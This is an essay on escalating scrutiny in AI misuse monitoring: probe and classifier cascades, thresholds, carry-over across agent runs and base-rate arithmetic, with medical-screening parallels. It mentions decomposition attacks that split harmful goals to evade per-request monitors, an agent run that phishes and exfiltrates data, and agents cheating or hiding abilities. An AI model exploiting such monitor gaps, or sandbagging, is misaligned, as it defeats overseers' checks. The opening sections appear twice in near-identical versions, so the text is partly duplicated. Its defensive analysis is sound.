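# Escalating Scrutiny After Warning Signs in AI Monitoring

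## The question and the probabilities behind it

Companies that offer large language models screen their traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. When a model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision, they screen those actions too. A check cheap enough to run on everything tends to make many mistakes, and a more accurate one tends to be too expensive for that, so operators commonly run several in a row. Escalating scrutiny means letting a suspicious result at one check change what happens at the next. Medicine, factory inspection and statistics all have older versions of this practice.

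Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain strain of ransomware spreads across a hospital's network. While the model writes its answer, a small classifier gives the exchange a score above the operator's threshold for suspicion. The user might be planning an extortion, or might run the hospital's network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful requests in cybersecurity look very much like common and valuable requests from defenders. The operator must decide what, if anything, to change in response to the score.

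### A monitoring pipeline

Here, a check is any test of an output, a user or an agent's work, whether done by a small classifier, a language model or a person. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor down into the part of the record it receives, the points at which it runs, and a function that turns the material into a suspicion score (from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments). The operator picks a threshold, and a flag, or warning, means only that the score reached it.

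Probes take the least compute of the checks now in use. They are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes as it processes text. A second language model instructed to look for misuse is more flexible but takes far more compute. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running one about as capable as the monitored model over every interaction could double the cost. Human reviewers are slower than either, and there are few of them.

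When a monitor flags an exchange, the operator can log the flag, block the exchange or send it to another check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a shorter pipeline built at Anthropic, in which a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The probe therefore flagged about 110 exchanges for every one marked for refusal. If every flag had led to a refusal, nobody would have tolerated the probe. Anthropic's public account compares the system to an employee who takes a doubtful request to a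 manager, where an earlier version might have turned the customer away.

### Three ways to respond

The word "escalation" covers three different changes, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The operator can call a stronger check, which is more accurate but costs more. In the purest version, the operator uses the flag only to choose which exchanges get the stronger check. In an earlier design by Cunningham and colleagues, a small language model screened all traffic, about 10% went on to a classifier some three times its size, and the classifier's score alone determined the outcome.

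The operator can instead lower the threshold of a later check. Suppose every exchange gets a second check, which normally flags at a score of 8 out of 10. After a warning from the first check, the operator lowers that threshold to 6. The second check gathers no extra information, but it now flags on weaker evidence. Axelsson (1999) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a looser standard catches more intrusions but also misclassifies more innocent activity. This tradeoff holds for any detector.

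Alternatively, the operator can leave the later threshold unchanged and combine the first result with the later evidence before comparing the total to that threshold. The final version of Anthropic's system does this in addition to calling a stronger check. When the probe's score leads to escalation, that score also counts toward the final decision, which is based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. Both scores are expressed as logits (logarithms of odds).

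Lowering the threshold after a first flag and adding the first check's score both make a second flag more likely, but only adding the score accounts for how strong the first warning was. A threshold that drops from 8 to 6 after any flag treats an exchange that barely tripped the first check the same as one that scored near the maximum. An operator who adds the probe's score and also lowers the threshold because the probe flagged the exchange has counted one warning twice. A human reviewer who knows about the earlier flag could easily do the same without noticing.

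### What the flag attaches to

A flag can attach to a single output, to the user who prompted it, or to an agent run, which is the sequence of steps an AI agent takes on one task. The natural unit in the ransomware example is the exchange, but for agents a single exchange often cannot be the unit. Pramod and colleagues describe a run in which the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and at message 67 moves to mail the stolen data to an attacker. A flag on the draft bears on how closely to check the messages after it. They also test monitors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests. Their attacks use between three and thirteen requests, none of which accomplishes the goal alone, so there is little to find when each request is checked separately.

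Carry-over means letting a flag on one item affect how other items from the same user or run are checked. It changes the question, because an operator who watches users wants to know whether a person is a bad actor, and a single odd request is weak evidence of that. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of computer networks, starts from the small share of hackers among users and examines how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting against the user. It compares the result with "m strikes" rules, under which the operator acts after a fixed number of signals.

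The probabilities also depend on how harmful exchanges are spread across users. If a service handles 1,000 harmful exchanges, they may come from 1,000 people who each tried once or from ten people who each tried a hundred times. The rate of harm per exchange is the same in both cases, but after a warning about one exchange, the user's next one is much more likely to be harmful in the second case. Accuracy measured on separate exchanges cannot show how likely that is.

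### Sensitivity, false positives and the base rate

Most of the calculations that follow use one invented service. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 0.1%.

The first check has a sensitivity of 90%: it flags 90% of the harmful exchanges. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 5% of the harmless ones. (Medical writers often give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

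| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| First check clears | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

These accuracy figures are in line with current tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set a probe to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs and found that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The match is rough because their detection rate counts passages, while their false positive rate counts whole runs. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had language models read the logs of AI agents. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities.

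The operator, though, sees a flag and wants to know how likely the case is to be harmful. This probability is the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 900 out of 50,850, or 1.8%.

This tends to surprise people, including Axelsson, who gives the textbook example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% error rate applies to a vastly larger group of healthy people. Predictive value depends on both the check and the population. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 95% of the first check's flags are right. The figure falls to 67% when one case in ten is harmful, and to 15% when one in a hundred is. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, therefore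 recalculates its results at assumed rates of harm. It notes that precision (another name for predictive value) on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

Security teams have dealt with numbers like these for decades. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. If a detector flags 70% of the intruders' records, its false positive rate has to fall to one in 100,000 before even 58% of its alarms are genuine. Measurements from practice are worse. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason, so even a detector that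 works correctly can produce many useless alarms.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same result follows from a short formula, which has the advantage of keeping the check and the population apart. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. Before any check, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. Then:

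posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for a flag from the first check and 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, for a clear result. The odds after a flag are therefore 18 to 999, or 1 to 55.5, which is equivalent to the 1.8% probability given earlier. After a clear result they are roughly 1 to 9,490.

In *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short guide for doctors, Deeks and Altman (2004) say that a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence in most circumstances. For example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease and raises a patient's chance of the disease from 10% to 69%. A flag with a ratio of 18 is nearly as strong, but the probability for the flagged exchange is still only 1.8% because it started so low.

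Their smoking data also show that an operator loses information by reducing a score to flag or no flag. The ratio is 20 for people with 40 or more pack-years (packs a day times years of smoking), but 1.01, which is almost no evidence, for those with between 20 and 40. A single cutoff at 20 pack-years gives everyone above it a ratio of about 2.5, which is too low for the heaviest smokers and too high for the rest. The 18 in the running example is a similar average over every score above the threshold.

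I hesitate to assume that a monitor's likelihood ratio is fixed, even though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, are generally considered stable for a given test.

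## The question and the probabilities behind it

Companies that offer large language models screen the models' traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. When a model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision, they also screen its steps. Checks cheap enough to run on everything tend to make many mistakes, and more accurate ones tend to cost too much to run on everything, so operators commonly run several in a row. Escalating scrutiny means letting a suspicious result at one check change what happens at the next. Medicine, factory inspection and statistics have older versions of it.

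Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain strain of ransomware spreads across a hospital's network. While the model writes its answer, a small classifier gives the exchange a score above the operator's threshold for suspicion. The user might be planning an extortion, or might run the hospital's network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful cybersecurity requests look very much like common and valuable requests from defenders. The operator now has to decide what, if anything, to do in response to the score.

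### A monitoring pipeline

Here, a check is any test of an output, a user or an agent's work, whether a small classifier, a language model or a person runs it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by the part of the record it receives, when it runs, and the function that turns that material into a suspicion score (from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments). The operator picks a threshold, and a score that passes it is a flag, or warning.

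The cheapest checks now in use are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes as it processes text. A second language model instructed to look for misuse is more flexible but far more expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. Human reviewers are slower still, and there are few of them.

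When a monitor flags an exchange, the operator can log the flag, block the exchange, or send it to another check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response, in that order. Researchers at Anthropic built a shorter pipeline, in which a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic has publicly compared this referral to taking a doubtful request to a manager. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. The probe therefore flagged about 110 exchanges for each one marked for refusal. If every flag had led to a refusal, the service would have turned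 away about one exchange in eighteen.

### Three ways to respond

The word "escalation" covers three different changes, and they have different consequences.

The operator can run a stronger check, which is more accurate but costs more. In the purest version, the flag determines which exchanges get the stronger check but is not used in the final decision. In an earlier design of this kind by Cunningham and colleagues, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a classifier about three times its size, whose score alone determined the outcome for those exchanges.

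The operator can instead lower the threshold of a later check. Suppose every exchange gets a second check regardless of the first result, and the second check normally flags scores of 8 out of 10 or higher. After a warning from the first check, the operator lowers that threshold to 6 without changing how the second check scores the exchange. Axelsson (1999) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a looser standard catches more intrusions but also misclassifies more innocent activity.

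The operator can instead leave the later threshold unchanged and count the first result as part of the evidence needed to reach it. The final version of Anthropic's system does this as well as calling a stronger check. It uses the probe's score to decide whether to escalate an exchange to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores to reach a verdict. The deciding score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's, with both expressed as logits (logarithms of odds).

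Lowering a threshold and adding a score can look the same from outside because both make a second flag more likely after a first, but only adding a score accounts for how strong the first warning was. A threshold that drops from 8 to 6 after any flag treats an exchange that barely tripped the first check the same as one that scored near the maximum, while a combined score distinguishes them. An operator who adds the probe's score and also lowers the threshold because the probe flagged has counted one warning twice. A human reviewer who knows about the earlier flag could easily do the same without noticing.

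### What the flag attaches to

A flag can attach to a single output, to the user who prompted it, or to an agent run, the sequence of steps that an AI agent takes on one task. The exchange is the natural unit in the ransomware example, but it often cannot be for agents. Pramod and colleagues describe a run in which the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords it receives, logs in, and at message 67 moves to email the stolen data to an attacker. A flag on the draft affects how closely anyone should check the later messages. Pramod and colleagues also test monitors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests. Their attacks use three to thirteen requests, none of which accomplishes the goal alone, so a check that considers each request separately has little to find.

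Carry-over means letting a flag on one item affect how the operator checks other items from the same user or run. For an operator who monitors users, the question then becomes whether the person is a bad actor, and one odd request is weak evidence either way. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of computer networks, examines how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting on it, given that only a small share of users are hackers. It compares the resulting rule with others in common use, including "m-strike" policies.

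The arithmetic also depends on whether the unit is the exchange or the user. If a service handles 1,000 harmful exchanges, they may come from 1,000 people who each tried once or from ten people who each tried a hundred times. The rate of harm per exchange is the same, but in the second case a warning about one exchange is much stronger evidence that the user's next one will be harmful. Accuracy figures for separate exchanges cannot distinguish the two cases.

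### Sensitivity, false positives and the base rate

Most of the calculations use the same invented service. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 0.1%.

The first check has a sensitivity of 90%: it flags 90% of the harmful exchanges. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 5% of the harmless ones. (Medical writers often give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

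| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| First check clears | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

These accuracy figures are in line with current tools. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set a probe to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs, and it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The comparison is rough because the 5% counts whole runs and the 93.1% counts passages. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had language models read the logs of AI agents. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding what they could do.

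The operator, though, starts with a flag and needs to know how likely the flagged case is to be harmful. This probability is the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 900 out of 50,850, or 1.8%.

Axelsson gives the textbook example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick people and 1% of them also test positive. Predictive value therefore depends on both the check and the population. When half the cases in a test set are harmful, 95% of the first check's flags are right. That falls to 67% when one case in ten is harmful, and to 15% when one in a hundred is. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, recalculates its results at assumed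 rates of harm for this reason, since precision (another name for predictive value) on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

Security teams have faced this problem for decades. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. If a detector has a sensitivity of 70%, its false positive rate must fall to one in 100,000 before even 58% of its alarms are genuine. The proportion can be much worse in practice. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, so a detector can produce many useless alarms without being faulty.

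### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same result follows from a short formula, which has the advantage of keeping the check and the population apart. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. Before any check, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. Then:

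posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A flag from the first check has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The odds after a flag are therefore 18 to 999, or 1 to 55.5, which is the 1.8% probability given earlier. The odds after a clear result are roughly 1 to 9,490.

In *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short guide for doctors, Deeks and Altman (2004) write that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence in most circumstances. For example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease and raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 10% to 69%. A flag with a ratio of 18 is nearly as strong, but the probability for the flagged exchange is still only 1.8% because it started so low.

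Their smoking data also show what information an operator loses by reducing a score to flag or no flag. Smoking for 40 or more pack-years (packs a day times years of smoking) has the ratio of 20. Between 20 and 40 pack-years, the ratio is 1.01, which is essentially no evidence. A single cutoff at 20 pack-years gives everyone above it a ratio of about 2.5, which is too low for the heaviest smokers and too high for the rest. The 18 in the running example comes from lumping scores together in the same way.

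*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, as generally stable for a given test. That assumption is less safe for monitors. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones, and attackers have an incentive to look for inputs that a monitor handles badly.

The running example also includes a stronger check with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 95. It costs 100 times as much per call as the first check, which is a moderate assumption given published figures. The small language model in Cunningham and colleagues' earlier design cost about a third as much as the classifier behind it, while Kramár and colleagues put their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model.

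If both checks flag, the odds can be multiplied by 18 and then by 95, giving about 1.7 to 1, only if the checks are conditionally independent. This means that among harmful cases, and separately among harmless cases, one result does not predict the other. If both checks react to the word "ransomware", for example, the hospital's network administrator who trips the first will probably trip the second for the same reason, and the second flag then multiplies the odds by much less than 95. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. This is encouraging, but a lower correlation does not establish independence, and they measured it on attempted jailbreaks, which does not show how often both checks wrongly flag the same harmless user.

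### Acting on the flag, or ignoring it

Suppose the operator refuses every exchange that the first check flags. This stops 900 harmful exchanges and turns away 49,950 harmless ones, about 55 for each harmful one. Refusing them all is justified only if letting a harmful exchange through is more than about 55 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may well be true of help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend for most kinds of misuse, particularly when a second check is available. A very high score can justify stronger action than an average flag does. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and consult a language model only for scores in between. False alarms also do harm when a flag alerts a person instead of triggering a refusal. Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms are mostly false would soon learn to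 ignore all of them.

Discarding the flag is wasteful too. Flagged exchanges make up 5% of traffic but contain 90% of the harm, and the odds of harm are about 171 times as high for a flagged exchange as for a cleared one. If the operator can run the stronger check on 50,850 exchanges, checking a random sample of all traffic would reach about 51 harmful exchanges, while checking the flagged ones would reach 900.

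The first result is still useful with a bigger budget. Running the stronger check alone on every exchange would cost 100 times as much as running the first check. It would flag 950 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Following up on flags can only catch harmful exchanges that were flagged. The first check cleared 100 harmful exchanges along with 949,050 harmless ones, so following up on its flags won't find those 100.

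## Serial screening in medicine

When doctors screen for a rare disease, most positives from a test cheap enough to give to everyone are false alarms, and an operator screening for misuse has the same problem. Doctors usually deal with it by serial testing, which means giving a second test only to people who test positive on the first, and acting only if both are positive. In parallel testing, everyone gets both tests and a positive on either is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) records the nicknames "believe the negative" for the serial rule and "believe the positive" for the parallel rule.

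### How two tests combine

Let the first test have sensitivity Se₁ and false positive rate F₁, and the second Se₂ and F₂. Assume the tests are conditionally independent.

Under serial testing, a sick person gets treatment only if both tests flag. The first flags a share Se₁ of the sick, and the second flags a share Se₂ of those. The same reasoning applies to healthy people, so:

serial sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

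serial false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

Under parallel testing, it is easier to count the people who escape. A sick person goes undetected only if both tests miss, and a healthy person avoids a false alarm only if both tests clear:

parallel sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)

parallel false positive rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

Net specificity is therefore 1 − F₁F₂ for serial testing and (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) for parallel testing. These formulas assume that the tests' errors are independent, partly for convenience. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, this assumption simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors are related.

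In the running example, the stronger check flags 855 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the first check flagged, and about 500 of the 49,950 harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Stronger check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Serial: both must flag | 855 | about 500 | 63% |
| Parallel: either may flag | 995 | about 59,440 | 1.6% |

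Serial testing raises the predictive value from 1.8% to 63%, and the operator runs the stronger check on only 50,850 exchanges. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the stronger check wrongly clears 45 harmful exchanges. A confirming test can remove false alarms but cannot recover the 100 harmful exchanges that the first check missed. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly argue that in clinical pathways, a first test with poor sensitivity undermines the sequence however good the second test is.

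This is why programmes usually put a very sensitive test first and a very specific one second, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes for HIV. Parallel testing makes sense when missing a case would be terrible and the response to a flag is mild. An operator who refused every exchange flagged by either check would refuse about sixty harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

### HIV testing

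A single positive HIV test can be weak evidence of infection, even though the tests are very accurate. *Multi-Centre Evaluation of the Determine HIV Combo Assay* compared a rapid test with laboratory results on 3,190 specimens, of which 39 were truly positive. The rapid test wrongly flagged only 18 of the 3,151 negative specimens, but those 18 were about a third of the 52 specimens it flagged.

Laboratories therefore follow a positive result with a different test. *When Acute Epstein-Barr Virus Mimics HIV* describes the modern sequence, which begins with an immunoassay that detects both antibodies to HIV and p24, a protein of the virus. If that is positive, the laboratory runs an assay that distinguishes antibodies to the two types of HIV. If the results disagree, it tests for the virus's genetic material. A disagreement may mean that the infection is new, because the first test can detect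 p24 about two weeks after infection, while antibodies take about three weeks to become detectable. The third test can find early infections that the second can miss. A strictly serial rule could miss them too, because it would clear the patient at the first disagreement.

A positive rapid HIV test is much more reliable when a second test is also positive. In *True and False Positive HIV Point of Care Test Results*, a study of African women at risk of HIV, the positive result was false at 89 of the 99 visits where only one of two rapid tests was positive, but at only 7 of the 409 where both were. The other ten split results came from women who did have HIV, so a split result did not rule out infection.

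Some programmes settle split results with a tie-breaker, which lets the first positive count towards the verdict. *Potential for false positive HIV test results* follows 3,388 people through such a sequence. The first test flagged 1,275 of them, and the second confirmed 984. The other 291 took a third test, which cleared 262 and flagged 29. A highly specific DNA test then showed that 14 of those 29 were not infected. Nearly half of the positives that depended on the tie-breaker were false, and reporting them in the same way as two straight positives would hide that. An operator who keeps running checks on a suspicious exchange until a second one flags it could get similarly unreliable positives.

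### Stool tests and colonoscopy

Many countries screen for bowel cancer with a test that measures traces of blood in stool. A positive result leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove growths during the procedure. Colonoscopy is far more invasive than the stool test and close to decisive, so the programme's main choice is how much blood should count as a positive.

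Countries use very different stool-test thresholds for referring people to colonoscopy. In *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026) applied the thresholds of 30 countries to 7,398 people in Germany, all of whom had a colonoscopy whatever their stool result. The thresholds ranged from 8.5 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram in Flanders to 120 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. For every 100,000 people screened, 17,598 would go to colonoscopy at the Flemish threshold and 687 of 700 cancers would be caught, compared with 2,636 colonoscopies and 389 cancers caught at the English threshold.

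The lower threshold therefore requires about 50 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found, though it also finds some 3,460 more advanced precancerous growths. These estimates are based on only 54 actual cancers, so the sensitivities are imprecise. The 56% sensitivity at the highest threshold, for example, could plausibly be anything from 41% to 69%, but the direction of the trade-off is clear. Ola and colleagues explain that many countries choose a high threshold to limit the demand for colonoscopy. The capacity for second tests thus determines how suspicious a first result must be to trigger one, and an operator with few human reviewers faces much the same constraint.

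The formulas also hold only if people who test positive have the second test. In *Application of a Quantitative POCT-FIT Based on Near-Infrared Fluorescence Immunochromatography*, only 51% of people positive on one stool test and 53% of those positive on another had the follow-up colonoscopy. If a stool test detects 90% of cancers but half of the people it flags never have the follow-up, the programme finds about 45% of cancers, assuming that people with and without cancer attend equally often. AI monitoring would lose sensitivity in the same way if reviewers checked only half of the flagged agent runs.

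### Mammograms with one reader or two

In breast screening, a low first score can reduce scrutiny without ending it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this usual reading or to a new procedure in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

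*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with the AI system and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had 44.2% less screen-reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline refers to cancers that surface between screening rounds, which fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. This result is less certain because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

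MASAI is good evidence that a programme can shift radiologists' attention from low-scoring mammograms to high-scoring ones without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence about what the second reader contributed, because the AI system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas in the images, and part of the gain in sensitivity may have come from that help. The design avoids the worst feature of serial testing, since a radiologist still looked at the mammogram of a woman with cancer and a low score.

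Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI result from the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and any with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The radiologists and the AI thus selected cases in parallel, and the conference reviewed them as a serial step. This approach can recover cases that one reader misses, provided the conference can handle the extra work.

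### Surveillance after a polyp

In the practices described so far, a first positive affects only how doctors resolve that one suspicion. Under surveillance, it also changes how often they examine the person afterwards, which makes surveillance the closest medical counterpart to carry-over. There is some reason to examine people more often even after a false alarm. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that, among 497,343 Swedish women, 11.3% of those with a false-positive mammogram developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others, though closer examination afterwards might account for part of the gap.

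The best-documented case is the removal of adenomas, bowel polyps that can turn into cancer. The polyp itself is gone, but the patient may grow others, so doctors schedule another colonoscopy. For years, three or four small adenomas meant a return after three years. Tao and Yao (2026), in *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance*, compare how four sets of guidelines have since treated such patients:

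| Guideline | Earlier advice | Current advice |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3 years (2013) | Return to routine screening (2020) |
| United Kingdom | 3 years (2010) | Return to routine screening (2020) |
| United States | 3 years (2012) | 3–5 years (2020) |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 years (2015) | 3 years (2022) |

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) changed its advice largely because it changed the outcome it used to judge risk. Its 2013 guideline relied mainly on how often patients later developed advanced polyps or cancer. By 2020, large cohort studies had followed patients long enough to count cancers and deaths. In one study of 15,935 patients, those with three or more non-advanced adenomas had no clear increase in cancer over 13 years compared with people with no adenomas, while those with advanced adenomas had three times the risk. In another study of 236,089 people, patients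 with non-advanced adenomas under 20 millimetres had about a third of the cancer rate expected in the general population.

The society kept the three-year interval for patients with an adenoma of at least 10 millimetres, severely abnormal cells or at least five adenomas. It also warned that frequent surveillance cannot make up for a poor first examination. Among 11,944 patients, those whose first colonoscopy was incomplete had an 80% higher risk of later cancer, whether or not they had surveillance.

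Chang, AlAwadhi and colleagues (2026) dispute the looser intervals in *The Longer the Wait, the Greater the Risk*. They object that earlier reviews compared patients who had one or two small adenomas with polyp-free people or the general population. That comparison shows whether the patients are at unusual risk, but an operator or a doctor choosing an interval needs to know how similar patients fare on different schedules. The objection seems logically right to me, since people at ordinary risk can still benefit from an examination.

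*Long-term colorectal cancer incidence after adenoma removal and the effects of surveillance*, a British cohort study of 28,972 patients, gives the objection some support. A single surveillance visit was associated with 40–50% less cancer at every level of risk. But the same proportional reduction prevents far fewer cancers per colonoscopy in the low-risk group, which had 140 cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 366 in the high-risk group. Patients who attend surveillance may also differ from those who don't.

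More recent Korean evidence points towards shorter intervals between colonoscopies. *Polyp size should influence colonoscopy timing, study finds* (Koehn, 2026) describes a study of 16,870 adults in which the five-year risk of advanced growths was 1.3% for people with no adenoma and 4.0% for those with one or two non-advanced adenomas. But the European society had given advanced growths less weight than cancer itself as an outcome. Both findings can be true if most of these growths would not have become cancer, or if routine screening catches them in time.

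Randomised trials should give better evidence than either kind of cohort. The *European Polyp Surveillance Trial* assigns patients with low-risk adenomas to a colonoscopy after five or ten years, and those with high-risk adenomas to one every three or five years. Its main outcome is cancer within ten years.

Doctors have been slow to reduce surveillance after polyp removal. *Time trends in post-polypectomy surveillance guideline adherence* covers more than 90,000 colonoscopies. In 2020, doctors set too short an interval for 98.4% of patients whose polyps needed no surveillance. By late 2024 the figure was still 85.1%, although the typical interval in those cases had grown from three years to five. Excess surveillance leaves fewer colonoscopies for other people. ESGE cites an estimate that inappropriate examinations waste a third of the surveillance workload in an organised screening programme.

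### False alarms over many rounds

A false positive rate that looks tolerable for one test can produce a high chance of at least one false alarm over many tests. Joann Elmore and colleagues examined ten years of records for 2,400 women aged 40 to 69 at entry. *False-Positive Screening Results for Breast Cancer* (Kirchner, 1998) summarises their results: 6.5% of the mammograms were false positives, and the estimated chance of at least one false positive after ten mammograms was 49.1%. Treating each mammogram as an independent 6.5% risk gives nearly the same figure, 48.9% (1 − 0.935¹⁰).

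The women had a median of only four mammograms each, so the ten-mammogram figure is a projection. Of these women, 23.8% actually had a false-positive mammogram. The University of Washington's *Breast cancer screening exams produce high level of false positive results* (1998) reports that these and false alarms in physical breast examinations led to 870 outpatient appointments, 539 further mammograms, 186 ultrasounds and 188 biopsies. Every $100 spent on screening led to another $33 spent on false positives.

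*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) used almost three million examinations of 903,495 American women. With annual digital mammography, the chance of at least one false-positive recall over ten years was 56.3%. A newer three-dimensional technique lowered it to 49.6%, while screening every two years with the older technique lowered it to 38.1%. Screening less often therefore reduced false alarms more than the newer technique did, though this comparison leaves out any cancers found later because of the longer gap between screenings.

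The burden of false alarms also varies with breast density. Among women in their forties who had the newer technique every year, the ten-year chance of one was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. Healthy women whose tissue is hard to read get more of the follow-up, much as a hospital's security staff would get more of the scrutiny meant for extortionists. False alarms can also discourage people from returning. *Likelihood of Return for Screening Low After False-Positive Mammogram* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a study of more than a million women in which those with a false positive were less likely to come back for screening.

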